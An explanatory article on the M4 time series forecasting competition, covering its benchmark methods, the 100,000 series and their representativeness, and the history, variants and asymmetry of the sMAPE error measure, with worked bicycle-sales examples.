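# The M4 forecasting competition and the sMAPE error measure: what they compare and how to read the results

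## Forecasting competitions and the basic methods they compare

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia, organised the M4 time series forecasting competition in 2018. Entrants received the histories of 100,000 series from fields such as business, finance, industry and demography, and forecast how each would continue. The organisers compared 61 methods: 49 submissions, ten benchmarks and two other standards of comparison. They ranked the entries by a score that combined two error measures, one of which is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). Researchers still use the M4 data to test new methods, so the competition and sMAPE appear often in the forecasting literature.

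### A small example

A time series is a sequence of values of one quantity, recorded at regular intervals. Here is an invented one, the number of bicycles that a shop sells each month:

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| Year 2 | 45 | 50 | 80 | *90* | *100* | *110* | | | | | | |

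Suppose a forecaster works at the end of March in year 2 and knows the fifteen values up to then. March is the forecast origin, the last observation that a method may use. The forecaster must predict sales for April, May and June, so the horizon is three months. A point forecast is a single number for one of those months, with no statement of how uncertain it is. The figures in italics are the actual sales, which the forecaster does not see.

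### The methods

The simplest method, Naive, repeats the last observed value, so it forecasts 80 for April, May and June. If a series moves up or down by pure chance from one period to the next, its past values can't improve on this forecast. Naive does badly for a shop with a summer peak. A seasonal variant repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, which here gives 80, 95 and 100.

Naive2, the yardstick in M4's score, applies Naive after removing seasonality, provided a test detects any. The organisers published their code, and *R/benchmarks.R*, an adaptation of it for the statistical language R, contains the exact rule. Write $r_k$ for the autocorrelation at lag $k$, meaning the correlation between a series and its own values $k$ periods earlier. A monthly series of $n$ observations counts as seasonal if

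$$|r_{12}| > 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1+2\,(r_1^2+\dots+r_{11}^2)}{n}}$$

which corresponds to a significance level of 10%. Series with fewer than three full cycles (36 observations, for monthly data) count as non-seasonal without any test. The bicycle shop has fifteen observations, so Naive2 gives it the same flat 80 as Naive, summer peak or not.

With a longer history, the code would estimate a factor for each calendar month. If the factors were 0.8 for March, 1.0 for April, 1.1 for May and 1.2 for June, Naive2 would divide March's 80 by 0.8 to get an adjusted level of 100. It would then multiply that level by each later month's factor to forecast 100 for April, 110 for May and 120 for June. The smoothing and Theta benchmarks described below use the same adjustment.

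Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, object that the test detects seasonality too often. It assumes little correlation at the shorter lags, but M4 series are highly persistent. Each value is close to the one before, so it tends to resemble the value from a year earlier even when there is no seasonality. They prefer to run the test on growth rates, where it flags fewer series. When the test wrongly detects seasonality, Naive2 adjusts its forecasts for a pattern that is only noise, which is undesirable in a benchmark.

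Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of a series' level and moves it part of the way towards each new observation. If the shop's estimated level was 50 after February and the smoothing weight is 0.5, a March figure of 80 raises the level to 65. Simple exponential smoothing then forecasts 65 for every later month. Holt's method adds a running estimate of the slope. With a level of 65 and a slope of 5, it forecasts 70, 75 and 80 for the next three months, and its forecasts keep rising by 5 a month indefinitely. Damped smoothing shrinks the slope at every step. With a damping factor of 0.8, the increments are 4, 3.2 and 2.56, so the forecasts are 69, 72.2 and about 74.8, and they level off towards 85. Damping trends is the first of the general principles that Castle and colleagues draw from the M competitions.

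The Theta method fits a straight line to the history and builds a second series by doubling every observation's distance from that line. It forecasts the second series with simple smoothing, then averages that forecast with the extended line. Since the smoothed forecast is flat, the average has half the slope of the line, so Theta amounts to simple smoothing plus half the historical trend.

Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models form a larger family. The forecaster replaces the series with its changes from one period to the next, repeating this if necessary until the drift is gone, and predicts the next change from a weighted sum of earlier changes and earlier forecast errors. Older papers call this the Box–Jenkins approach, after the two statisticians who worked out how to choose the terms. Simple smoothing and Holt's method both correspond to particular ARIMA models, so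 in theory ARIMA can do whatever they do and more. Many statisticians therefore found it hard to accept that it did not forecast better.

Forecasters can also average the forecasts of several methods. M4's benchmark Comb averages simple, Holt and damped smoothing, which gives 68 for the shop's April sales. In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger tested such combinations on 106 series and found that they improved accuracy. The statistician Maurice Priestley objected that averaging could help only if the ARIMA model was inadequate, since the right model would be optimal on its own. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, answers that real data come from processes more complicated than any model, which would make every model inadequate in Priestley's sense.

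A neural network passes its inputs, here the latest observations, through layers of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit known values. Neural networks can represent relationships that the methods above cannot, but they require many more numbers to be estimated. They had performed poorly before M4. The one neural network in the M3 competition did relatively badly. In 2006, Sven Crone organised a contest for such methods on 111 of the M3 series, and none of the more than 60 algorithms beat the original M3 entrants. Hyndman blamed the shortness of those series, the longest of which had 126 observations, which he considered too few to train a good network.

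One way around that shortage is to use a global method, which learns some of its parameters from many series at once. The smoothing methods above are all local, meaning that the forecaster fits them to each series separately, so the smoothing weight for the bicycle shop depends only on that shop's fifteen values. Given the sales of 500 shops, a global method could learn one rule for how spring sales follow winter sales and apply it even to a shop with a short record. Each shop's forecast still starts from its own history.

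A method can combine local and global parts. Smyl (2020) describes an M4 entry in which exponential smoothing equations capture the level and seasonality of each individual series, while a neural network learns across series. Both statistical and machine learning methods can be local or global. For example, a neural network trained on a single series is local, while a plain regression that uses the same coefficients for thousands of series is global.

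### Why forecasters compete on withheld data

A method with many adjustable parameters may fit past data closely but forecast badly, because it can reproduce random variation as well as real patterns. Researchers therefore hide the last values of each series from the method and test its forecasts against them. But a researcher who already has the hidden values can keep adjusting the method until it does well on them. In their editorial *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) suggest that this had happened with the M3 data after almost twenty years of use. In a competition, all entrants forecast the same series, and the organiser withholds the outcomes until everyone has submitted.

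The M competitions grew out of a dispute over whether simple methods can forecast as accurately as ARIMA. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon told the Royal Statistical Society in London that simple methods had been at least as accurate on 111 series. Several statisticians did not believe it, and Chris Chatfield attributed the result to Makridakis and Hibon's lack of skill with Box–Jenkins modelling. For the first M competition, Makridakis therefore gave each method to someone who specialised in it. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports how seven experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. ARIMA modelling took more than an hour per series on average, so its expert covered only a sample of 111. Complex methods were again not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and averages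 of methods did well.

M2 was a small exercise with data from collaborating companies. M3, whose results appeared in 2000, returned to the original design with 3,003 series. The Theta method and the commercial program ForecastPro did best.

### The aims and rules of M4

By 2017 the debate had turned to machine learning. The journal *Neural Networks* had rejected a paper in which Makridakis and two colleagues compared machine learning methods with statistical ones, saying that newer machine learning models had already surpassed the statistical results. Makridakis asked which studies had shown this and got no reply. He wrote in Foresight's *M4 Competition begins 1 January 2018* that this led him to start M4. In *The M4 Competition* (2020), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos give the formal aims as replicating the earlier contests and extending them to more series, more methods and the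 evaluation of prediction intervals.

Entrants had from 1 January to 31 May 2018 to submit forecasts, without seeing the true continuations. The organisers released these on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. They also withheld the starting dates of the series, which made it harder to recognise a series and look up what came next. Each series had a single forecast origin. In a reply that appears in Hyndman's *M4 Forecasting Competition*, Makridakis explains that he considered several rounds of forecasts on live data but decided against them, mainly to keep the contest open to people who could not work on it full-time. About 50 of the 248 participating individuals and teams forecast all 100,000 series.

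The ten benchmarks were Naive, its seasonal variant, Naive2, the three smoothing methods, Theta, Comb and two simple neural networks. The two standards of comparison were automatic procedures, one for choosing an ARIMA model and one for choosing an exponential smoothing model. Anyone could download the benchmark code and compare a new method with the benchmarks.

The organisers changed their minds about entrants' code. Makridakis at first accepted programs that others could run but not read, because he feared that requiring source code would keep out people with commercially valuable methods. Hyndman (2017) reported in *M4 Forecasting Competition update* that by December 2017 the guidelines required most competitors to post their code publicly. Not all of them did, according to *M4 methods*, a description of the organisers' repository. Two of the organisers also entered a variant of Theta,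 which was not eligible for a prize.

Prediction intervals had their own score and prize. An interval is a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability, which was 95% in M4. The score adds the width of the range to a penalty of forty times the distance between the outcome and the range if the outcome falls outside it, then rescales the total for each series. If a forecaster gives 60 to 105 for the shop's June sales, the width contributes 45, and the actual 110 adds a penalty of 200. Lower scores are better, so narrow intervals help only if outcomes rarely fall outside them. The organisers received 20 valid sets of intervals and 49 of point forecasts.

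Hyndman had wanted entrants to submit the full probability distribution of each future value. Makridakis replied that this would have excluded more than 95% of methods, including those based on exponential smoothing. Hyndman disputed the exponential smoothing example because a standard statistical formulation of that method produces prediction intervals.

### Why errors need rescaling

Ranking point forecasts over 100,000 series means reducing more than a million errors per method to one number, and a plain average gives too much weight to series with large values. Suppose that a second series counts a country's new car registrations, around 100,000 a month. Method A is off by 5 on the shop's sales and by 2,000 on the registrations. Method B is off by 50 and 1,900. The average error is 1,002.5 for A and 975 for B, so B ranks first, even though its error on the shop's sales is about half of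 those sales and it is only slightly better on the registrations.

If we count the registrations in thousands instead, A's errors become 5 and 2, averaging 3.5, and B's become 50 and 1.9, averaging 25.95. A now has a much lower average error than B, even though the forecasts are the same.

To make the errors comparable, the organisers have to divide each one by something in the same units as its series. sMAPE uses the size of the actual and forecast values. The second measure in M4, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), uses the typical error of a naive forecast on the series' own history. In the 1982 competition, the relative performance of the methods changed with the measure used, sometimes considerably. Rescaling can also produce extreme values, and Makridakis and colleagues had to leave out a few series whose average percentage errors exceeded 1,000%. M4 ranks methods by the overall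 weighted average (OWA), which is the mean of a method's sMAPE and MASE after each has been divided by the corresponding figure for Naive2. Naive2 therefore scores exactly 1, and a lower score is better.

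## The 100,000 series

Histories in M4 range from thirteen yearly observations to almost ten thousand daily ones. The forecast horizon is six years for yearly series, 18 months for monthly series and two days for hourly series. The table below, with figures from Castle and colleagues, gives horizons and history lengths as numbers of observations. The histories exclude the values that the organisers withheld.

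| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest history | Longest history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 835 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 866 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 2,794 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 2,597 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 9,919 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 960 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the data, so they dominate the overall results. When Hyndman commented on the plans in 2017, he wanted daily and hourly data too, because such series can have several seasonal patterns at once. Electricity use, for instance, varies with both the time of day and the day of the week. M4 included daily and hourly series, but few of them. The hourly histories cover only 29 to 40 days, which is long enough for a method to learn a weekly cycle but not an annual one.

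The organisers also sorted the series into six domains. Micro stands for microeconomic series, such as one firm's sales, and macro for series about whole economies. The University of Nicosia published the breakdown:

| Domain | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Weekly | Daily | Hourly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 6,538 | 6,020 | 10,975 | 112 | 1,476 | 0 | 25,121 |
| Finance | 6,519 | 5,305 | 10,987 | 164 | 1,559 | 0 | 24,534 |
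| Macro | 3,903 | 5,315 | 10,016 | 41 | 127 | 0 | 19,402 |
| Industry | 3,716 | 4,637 | 10,017 | 6 | 422 | 0 | 18,798 |
| Demographic | 1,088 | 1,858 | 5,728 | 24 | 10 | 0 | 8,708 |
| Other | 1,236 | 865 | 277 | 12 | 633 | 414 | 3,437 |

Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020) report in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* that the organisers selected the series at random from a database of 900,000 on 28 December 2017. The organisers probably fixed the size of each frequency group in advance and drew at random within it, because the three large groups are round thousands and the three small ones add up to exactly 5,000. If so, they chose the mix of frequencies themselves. Fry and Brundage (2019), two data scientists at Google, ask in their commentary *The M4 forecasting competition* how the organisers arrived at that mix.

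*Kaggle forecasting competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2021) reports that M4 excluded series with missing values and intermittent series, in which some periods are zero, such as the daily sales of a spare part. Histories had to cover more than three full seasonal cycles, except that weekly series needed only 80 observations. The bicycle shop's fifteen months of sales would have been too short a history for M4.

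### Missing dates, names and related variables

For each series, entrants received a code, a domain label, a frequency and the numbers, but they did not know what the numbers measured. As Castle and colleagues point out, this meant that entrants could not use subject expertise or judgement. They could not, for example, recognise a series as bicycle sales and adjust the forecast because they might know that a new cycle lane was about to open nearby.

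Without dates, entrants could not model most calendar effects. They could still estimate a seasonal pattern for a monthly series, because every twelfth value belongs to the same calendar month, but they could not tell which values were for December or whether Easter fell in March or April in a given year. For daily series, they did not know whether a week had five observations or seven.

Dates can matter a great deal in forecasting sales. In 2014 Walmart ran a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, to forecast weekly sales by store and department. Bojer and Meldgaard found that all of the top eight contestants had shifted the data so that holidays lined up from year to year. The third-placed entry simply took a weighted average of the two closest weeks of the previous year and adjusted it for growth and warm days, and its error was only 4% above the winner's. No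 M4 entrant could have used this method, because it depends on knowing the dates.

The series also end at different times. Suppose the bicycle shop's history ends in March 2009 and a bicycle manufacturer's in December 2011. An entrant who assumes that both end in the same month will compare the shop's last sales with the manufacturer's output almost three years later, and any apparent relationship will be meaningless. Castle and colleagues conclude that the misaligned dates rule out methods that forecast several variables jointly. If an entrant did find the right alignment, the manufacturer's later figures could help predict the shop's later sales, which is a form of leakage.

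Global methods can still work with such data, because they learn general rules that do not depend on what other series did in the same month. They can also use the domain labels, as Smyl's neural network did, although Castle and her co-authors ignored them. The organisers' repository, which *M4 methods* describes, now lists the starting dates. Later researchers can use calendar information that the entrants lacked, which gives them an advantage in any comparison with the original entries.

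### How the series behave

All the values in M4 exceed 1. Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2020), in *Card forecasts for M4*, took logarithms of a series only if its smallest value was above 1, and every series met this condition. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage changes become equal steps, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as large as one from 1,000 to 1,100. The change in the logarithm from one period to the next is approximately the growth rate.

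To measure how long the effect of a disturbance lasts, Castle and colleagues fitted a simple equation to each series:

$$\log y_t = \mu + \rho \log y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the value in period $t$, $\mu$ is a constant and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance. If $\rho$ is 0.5, half of a disturbance's effect is gone after one period and three quarters after two. If $\rho$ is 1, the effect never fades, and the growth rate in each period is $\mu$ plus the new disturbance. The estimates of $\rho$ cluster near 1 at all six frequencies. The last observation is therefore a good starting point for a forecast in most M4 series, and a return to a long-run average is unlikely.

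Many of the short yearly series gave estimates above 1, which imply that growth keeps accelerating. Doornik and colleagues took care to avoid forecasting such growth, because one runaway forecast could distort a method's average error.

Growth rates are more stable than levels. In most series they vary around a fixed average, with an occasional shock much larger than the usual variation. Castle and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to the yearly and quarterly series and examined the remaining errors, over 2.6 million in all. The errors followed the normal distribution closely within two standard deviations of zero, but large errors were more common than that distribution implies.

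They then built a simulation that resembles the yearly data. In a typical simulated series, growth averages about 3% a year, with ordinary disturbances of about 6%. Each year also has a 1% chance of an extra shock, which raises the series by at least 36% or lowers it by at least 27%. At that rate, about 6% of six-year horizons would contain such a shock, which no method could foresee from the history alone. The simulation reproduces the average growth in the yearly data, the spread of that growth and the estimates of $\rho$. However, M4 contains a few breaks larger than any the simulation would produce.

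Many of the series are seasonal, but the share depends on the test. Doornik and colleagues compared average growth rates across seasons and detected seasonality in roughly half of the quarterly, monthly and weekly series, 7% of the daily ones and 96% of the hourly ones.

The seasonality test in the M4 benchmarks uses levels instead of growth rates, and persistence in the levels can produce a false positive. For example, a monthly series of 100 observations might have no seasonal pattern and an autocorrelation that falls smoothly from 0.97 at lag 1 to 0.97² at lag 2 and so on. At lag 12 the autocorrelation is still 0.97¹², or 0.69. This exceeds the threshold of 0.67 given by the Naive2 formula, so the test classifies the series as seasonal.

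Castle and colleagues found the effect strongest in M4's daily series, which they consider non-seasonal and tested with an assumed five-day cycle. In the competition itself, this error could affect only the quarterly, monthly and hourly benchmarks. The organisers set the seasonal period of weekly and daily series to 1, so the benchmarks never adjust them for seasonality. This causes the opposite problem for weekly series, because about half of them have a detectable seasonal pattern that Naive2 ignores.

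It is hard to forecast the daily series more accurately than Naive does. Castle and colleagues say this is expected because the data are largely financial, and financial prices move much like the random series for which Naive is the best method. Only 37% of the daily series are labelled as finance, though, so either the labels are imprecise or many of the other daily series behave the same way.

### How representative the series are

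The organisers wanted M4 to represent the real world as far as possible, Agathangelou and colleagues write. It is difficult to check whether they succeeded, because there is no list of all the series that people need to forecast. Researchers instead compare M4 with other collections. Most use a technique that Yanfei Kang and colleagues published in 2017, which summarises each series by six features:

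- spectral entropy, which is low if a few regular cycles or a smooth trend account for most of the variation, and high if the series resembles noise
- the strength of the trend
- the strength of the seasonal pattern
- the seasonal period, for example 12 for monthly data
- the autocorrelation at lag 1
- the Box–Cox parameter, which indicates whether the variation is steadier in the original values or after a transformation such as the logarithm

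Principal component analysis then finds the two weighted sums of these features that best preserve the differences between series. Each series becomes a point on a two-dimensional map, and two collections are alike if their points fill the same regions with similar density.

Spiliotis, Kouloumos and colleagues used this technique to compare M4 with older data sets used to test forecasting methods (*Are forecasting competitions data representative of the reality?*, 2020). They found that many of the older sets may not represent reality. M4 was more diverse than the earlier competitions, but it had no intermittent series and perhaps too few high-frequency series to guide the choice of a method for them.

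These findings are a reason to prefer M4 to the older collections, but they can't show that M4 is representative, because the study treats M4 as "proportionate to the real world" and measures the other data sets against it. If M4 has too many monthly series, for example, an older collection with a better balance would wrongly appear unrepresentative. Three of the study's four authors had also organised M4. An independent test would need a different benchmark, such as a sample of the series that companies actually forecast.

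*FFORMPP* (2019) placed M4 on a map built from the first and third M competitions and a large set of simulated series. The M4 series fell within the area those series covered. This is weak evidence about real forecasting work, because simulated series can fill parts of the map where real ones are rare. M4's daily series also looked very similar to one another, which the paper attributes to leakage. The 4,227 daily series may therefore be much less varied than readers would expect from so many.

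Bojer and Meldgaard compared M4 with business data from six Kaggle contests outside the M competitions: four on retail sales, one on restaurant visits and one on visits to Wikipedia pages. The contests had between 255 and about 210,000 series each, all daily or weekly. They removed the seasonal period from the features because it is a category known in advance. They measured seasonality over 7 days for daily series and over 52 weeks for weekly series with a long enough history.

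The M4 series were concentrated where trend and autocorrelation are strong. In all six Kaggle sets, the densest region lay further towards high entropy. One set, the sales of the grocery chain Corporación Favorita, extended beyond the area that M4 covered. Many of the Kaggle series were also intermittent. In four of the sets, more than 98% of the series contained zeros, compared with 16% for Walmart's weekly sales and 26% for Wikipedia.

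Part of this gap comes from how Bojer and Meldgaard prepared the data. They replaced missing values with zeros, including on days when a shop was closed, so a shop that shuts every Sunday can count as intermittent even if it sells hundreds of items every other day of the week. They also compared whole collections, and 95% of M4's series are yearly, quarterly or monthly, which they consider the most likely reason for the differences in trend and autocorrelation. Their results are good evidence that M4 as a whole does not resemble daily and weekly business data, but they do not show whether M4's monthly sales series resemble other monthly sales series. The Kaggle contests are also not a fair sample of business forecasting, and Bojer and Meldgaard acknowledge that the contests cover a narrower range of tasks than M4.

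Fry and Brundage compared M4 with Kaggle's 145,000 Wikipedia series alone and also found much higher entropy and weaker seasonality in the Wikipedia data. A neural network won the Wikipedia contest, whereas methods based on time series models did better in M4. Fry and Brundage suggest the differences in the data may have been a key reason. If so, M4's ranking of types of method would not apply to noisier daily data.

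The two contests also differed in other ways. Kaggle shows contestants a public ranking and lets them submit repeatedly. M4 did neither, and Hyndman had argued that such feedback leads to much better results. The two Walmart contests in Bojer and Meldgaard's review also complicate the explanation. Both used high-frequency sales data, yet most of the known methods among the top 25 were statistical. Neural networks and boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small sets of rules, became the leading methods only in the four later contests. Those contests used different data, but machine learning software had also improved by then, and six contests are too few to separate the two causes.

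### Problems that M4 does not test

M4 excluded all series with intermittent demand, which is probably its largest omission for retailers and manufacturers. If a shop sells a particular pump on two days out of ten, a forecaster has to predict both whether there will be a sale and how large it will be. M4's rankings don't show which method would do this best.

M4 also lacks new products. Fry and Brundage often have to forecast series with little or no history and must then rely on data from related series, whereas the shortest monthly history in M4 covers three and a half years. They would also like future competitions to include series that are constant, erratic or spread over several orders of magnitude, and to report accuracy separately for each type.

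Businesses also need forecasts that are consistent with each other. If the bicycle shop belongs to a chain, the forecasts for the bicycle models in each shop should add up to the forecast for that shop, and the shop forecasts should add up to the forecast for the chain. A large retailer may have millions of products in thousands of shops. M4 treated each series separately and did not require consistent totals. Bojer and Meldgaard report a related complaint from ForecastPro, whose program did best on M4's weekly series, that many of those series were unlike the weekly data its developers usually see in business.

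*Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) describes M4 as of limited use for evaluating global methods because its series are mostly unrelated and these methods tend to work better on series from similar sources. It mentions Smyl's entry as a notable exception. A global method that does badly on M4 might still do well on the sales of 500 similar shops.

Fry and Brundage write that forecasters almost always know more about a series than its past values. Forecasters may know the price, the weather, the product category or the dates of a promotion, and sometimes this information is more useful than the series' history. Fry and Brundage think the lack of such information in the M competitions may explain why pure machine learning methods did worse there than on Kaggle.

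The Kaggle contests only partly support this. In one Walmart contest, holidays were crucial for forecasting weekly sales, but temperature, fuel prices and unemployment were of little use. In Walmart's other contest, entrants had to forecast sales around extreme weather. The winner found that weather data barely improved accuracy, even though the contest supplied the actual weather rather than a forecast. The value of outside information therefore depends on the kind, and M4 can't measure it for any kind.

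The shortest interval in M4 is an hour, but some firms also need forecasts at five-minute intervals or for events at irregular times. Others care mainly about the upper end of the range. Google builds data centres for demand at the 95th percentile or higher, and Fry and Brundage say that getting this right can matter more than the point forecast. M4 evaluated 95% intervals but combined the errors at both ends in one score, so a method that is reliable only at the upper end gets no separate credit.

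Finally, each M4 series has a single forecast origin. In practice, a forecaster gets new data every month and can correct a method that has just failed. One principle Castle and colleagues propose is to update estimates as data arrive, especially after a failed forecast, but they could not examine it in their study of M4.

The organisers accepted the criticism about high-frequency data and outside information and designed the next competition, M5, to address it. It ran on Kaggle in 2020 with 42,840 daily series of Walmart sales, from single products up to whole states, and supplied prices, promotions and special events. Most of the series were intermittent, which *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) describes as a significant difference from earlier competitions. M5 covers only one retailer, so it supplements M4's broad collection rather than replacing it.

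## How sMAPE is calculated and in what sense it is symmetric

sMAPE is a variant of an older measure, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which expresses each error as a percentage of the actual value. If $y_t$ is the actual value in period $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast and $H$ the horizon, then

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{|y_t|}$$

Suppose a forecaster predicted that the bicycle shop would sell 80, 90 and 100 bicycles in April, May and June. It sold 90, 100 and 110, so each forecast was 10 too low. The percentage errors are 11.1%, 10% and 9.1%, and MAPE is their average, 10.1%.

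MAPE is unreliable when actual values are small or zero. If the forecast for a month is ten tandems and the shop sells one, the percentage error is 900%. If it sells none, the formula divides by zero. The 2011 post *tumbling dice*, on the blog of the software company SAS, therefore advises against using MAPE for intermittent demand.

Percentage errors can also be larger for high forecasts than for low ones. If forecasts can't be negative, the lowest possible forecast is zero, which has an error of 100%, but a high forecast can have an error of any size. In *Accuracy measures*, Makridakis (1993) gave the example that a forecast of 100 has an error of 33% when the actual value is 150, but a forecast of 150 has an error of 50% when the actual value is 100. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation* (Tofallis, 2015) shows that researchers who choose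 between methods by MAPE will systematically pick those that forecast too low.

The article by Stephan Kolassa and Roland Martin on which the SAS post is based examines dividing by the forecast instead, but this only swaps the 33% and the 50%. sMAPE divides by the average of the actual value and the forecast, here 125, and gives 40% in both cases.

### M4's formula

Castle and colleagues give the version that M4 used:

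$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac{100}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(|y_t|+|\hat{y}_t|)/2}$$

The table applies it to the low forecasts above and to a second set that is 10 too high each month. The high forecasts are the ones that Naive2 produced earlier for a shop with a longer history.

| | Actual | Low forecast | Score | High forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 90 | 80 | 10/85 = 11.8% | 100 | 10/95 = 10.5% |
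| May | 100 | 90 | 10/95 = 10.5% | 110 | 10/105 = 9.5% |
| June | 110 | 100 | 10/105 = 9.5% | 120 | 10/115 = 8.7% |
| sMAPE | | | 10.6% | | 9.6% |

Both sets have a MAPE of 10.1%, but the low forecasts have the higher sMAPE. Agathangelou and colleagues print the formula without the factor of 100, so 10.6% would appear as 0.106.

Kreinovich, Nguyen and Ouncharoen give a reason for dividing by the average of the two values, rather than by the larger one, for example, in *How to Estimate Forecasting Quality*. They treat the actual value and the forecast as two estimates of an unknown true quantity, and look for the smallest percentage error that could account for both. For an actual value of 100 and a forecast of 80, the answer is 11.1%, because both numbers lie within 11.1% of 90. M4's formula gives exactly twice that, 22.2%. The argument makes most sense if the recorded data are uncertain.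 There is less reason to treat the two values alike in a competition, where the recorded value is the target.

### Earlier versions and the mistakes about them

At least four other formulas have gone by this name or a similar one, and Hyndman traces them in his Hyndsight blog post *Errors on percentage errors*. The forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong proposed the first in 1985 as the "adjusted MAPE", with no absolute values in the denominator. Benito Flores halved it in 1986. Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" in 1993, without crediting Armstrong, and took the absolute value of the sum in the denominator. Makridakis and Hibon returned to Armstrong's denominator in their M3 paper. In an unpublished 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of the forecast and the actual value separately.

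Flores's scores are always half of Armstrong's, and Chen and Yang's are not multiplied by 100. Apart from scale, the versions differ only when an actual value or a forecast is negative. The last two columns below show each version's score for an actual value of 100 and a negative forecast.

| Version | Each term | Range its authors gave | True range | Forecast −50 | Forecast −150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
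| Armstrong 1985 | $2\lvert y-\hat y\rvert/(y+\hat y)$ | 0 to 200% | unlimited both ways | 600% | −1,000% |
| Flores 1986 | half of Armstrong's | up to 100% | unlimited both ways | 300% | −500% |
| Makridakis 1993 | $2\lvert y-\hat y\rvert/\lvert y+\hat y\rvert$ | | 0 upwards, no limit | 600% | 1,000% |
| Makridakis and Hibon 2000 | as Armstrong's | −200% to 200% | unlimited both ways | 600% | −1,000% |
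| Chen and Yang 2004 | $2\lvert y-\hat y\rvert/(\lvert y\rvert+\lvert\hat y\rvert)$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 2 |

M4 uses Chen and Yang's formula multiplied by 100, so sMAPE ranges from 0% to 200%. Hyndman considers this the most sensible version, if anyone is to use sMAPE at all, and suspects that Armstrong and Makridakis intended it.

The choice of definition mattered in M3, where all the data were positive but some of the forecasts were negative. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 scores with any of the definitions. For example, he calculated 12.76% for the Theta method, compared with the published 13.01%.

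Hyndman's list of mistakes includes a claim he made with Anne Koehler in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006), that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily than negative ones. Forecasters define the error as the actual value minus the forecast, so a positive error means that the forecast was too low, but MAPE penalizes forecasts that are too high more heavily. Hyndman thinks he and Koehler reversed the sign of the error.

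He returned to this history in *Errors on Percentage Errors* (2025), which opened a special feature on sMAPE in the practitioners' journal Foresight. In the same feature, Slawek Smyl proposed another version, msMAPE, to cope better with series that have large values or many zeros. Chen and Yang had already used that abbreviation for a formula with an extra term in the denominator. Kolassa, commenting on Smyl's proposal, called for simulations to show how any error measure behaves in different situations.

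The *SMAPE* documentation page for the Python library permetrics credits Armstrong with the version that M4 used and Makridakis with the halved one. Neither attribution agrees with Hyndman's account. The library offers both versions, and a forecast that scores 14% on M4's version scores 7% on the halved one. Anyone who compares a new result with M4's published figures should first check which version their software computes.

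### Two meanings of symmetry

One meaning of "symmetric" is that equal errors above and below the actual value receive equal scores. MAPE is symmetric in this sense, but sMAPE is not. With an actual value of 100, forecasts of 110 and 90 both have a percentage error of 10%, but their sMAPE terms are 10/105, or 9.5%, and 10/95, or 10.5%. The lower forecast has the larger sMAPE term because the forecast is part of the denominator, so a lower forecast makes the denominator smaller.

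Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, pointed this out, and Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on M3. Castle and colleagues show it algebraically. If the actual value is $\mu$ and the forecast misses by $\delta$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\mu$, then

$$\frac{2\delta}{2\mu+\delta}<\frac{2\delta}{2\mu-\delta}$$

where the left side is the term for the high forecast and the right side the term for the low one.

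The difference is slight for small errors and large for big ones. If the actual value is 100, a forecast that is 50 too high scores 40% and one that is 50 too low scores 66.7%. For errors of 90, the scores are 62.1% and 163.6%. A forecast can therefore be further from the actual value and still score better, as a forecast of 190 does compared with a forecast of 50. Goodwin and Lawton also warned that sMAPE does not always rise with the size of the error. Under Makridakis's 1993 formula, this can happen even among forecasts that are all too low. For the same actual value of 100, a forecast of −150 scores 1,000% and a forecast of −300 only 400%.

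The permetrics documentation, for example, wrongly states that all versions of sMAPE penalise over-forecasting more heavily than under-forecasting. That is true of MAPE, but sMAPE does the opposite. Readers can quickly check such claims with the pair 110 and 90.

"Symmetric" can also mean that swapping the actual value and the forecast doesn't change the score, which is true of sMAPE. The documentation for the R package Metrics on the website Quantargo uses the word in this sense, stating that `smape(x, y)` equals `smape(y, x)`.

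sMAPE gives a forecast of double the actual value the same score as a forecast of half of it. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 200 scores 66.7%. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the score, so a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 200 also scores 66.7%. Halving both numbers doesn't change it either, because sMAPE does not depend on the units, so a forecast of 50 for an actual value of 100 scores 66.7% too.

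The general rule, for positive values, follows from writing the error as a ratio. Let $d=\ln(\hat y/y)$, so that $\hat y = y\,e^{d}$. The actual value then cancels out:

$$\frac{2|\hat y-y|}{\hat y+y}=\frac{2|e^{d}-1|}{e^{d}+1}=2\tanh\frac{|d|}{2}=2\tanh\left(\tfrac12\left|\ln\frac{\hat y}{y}\right|\right)$$

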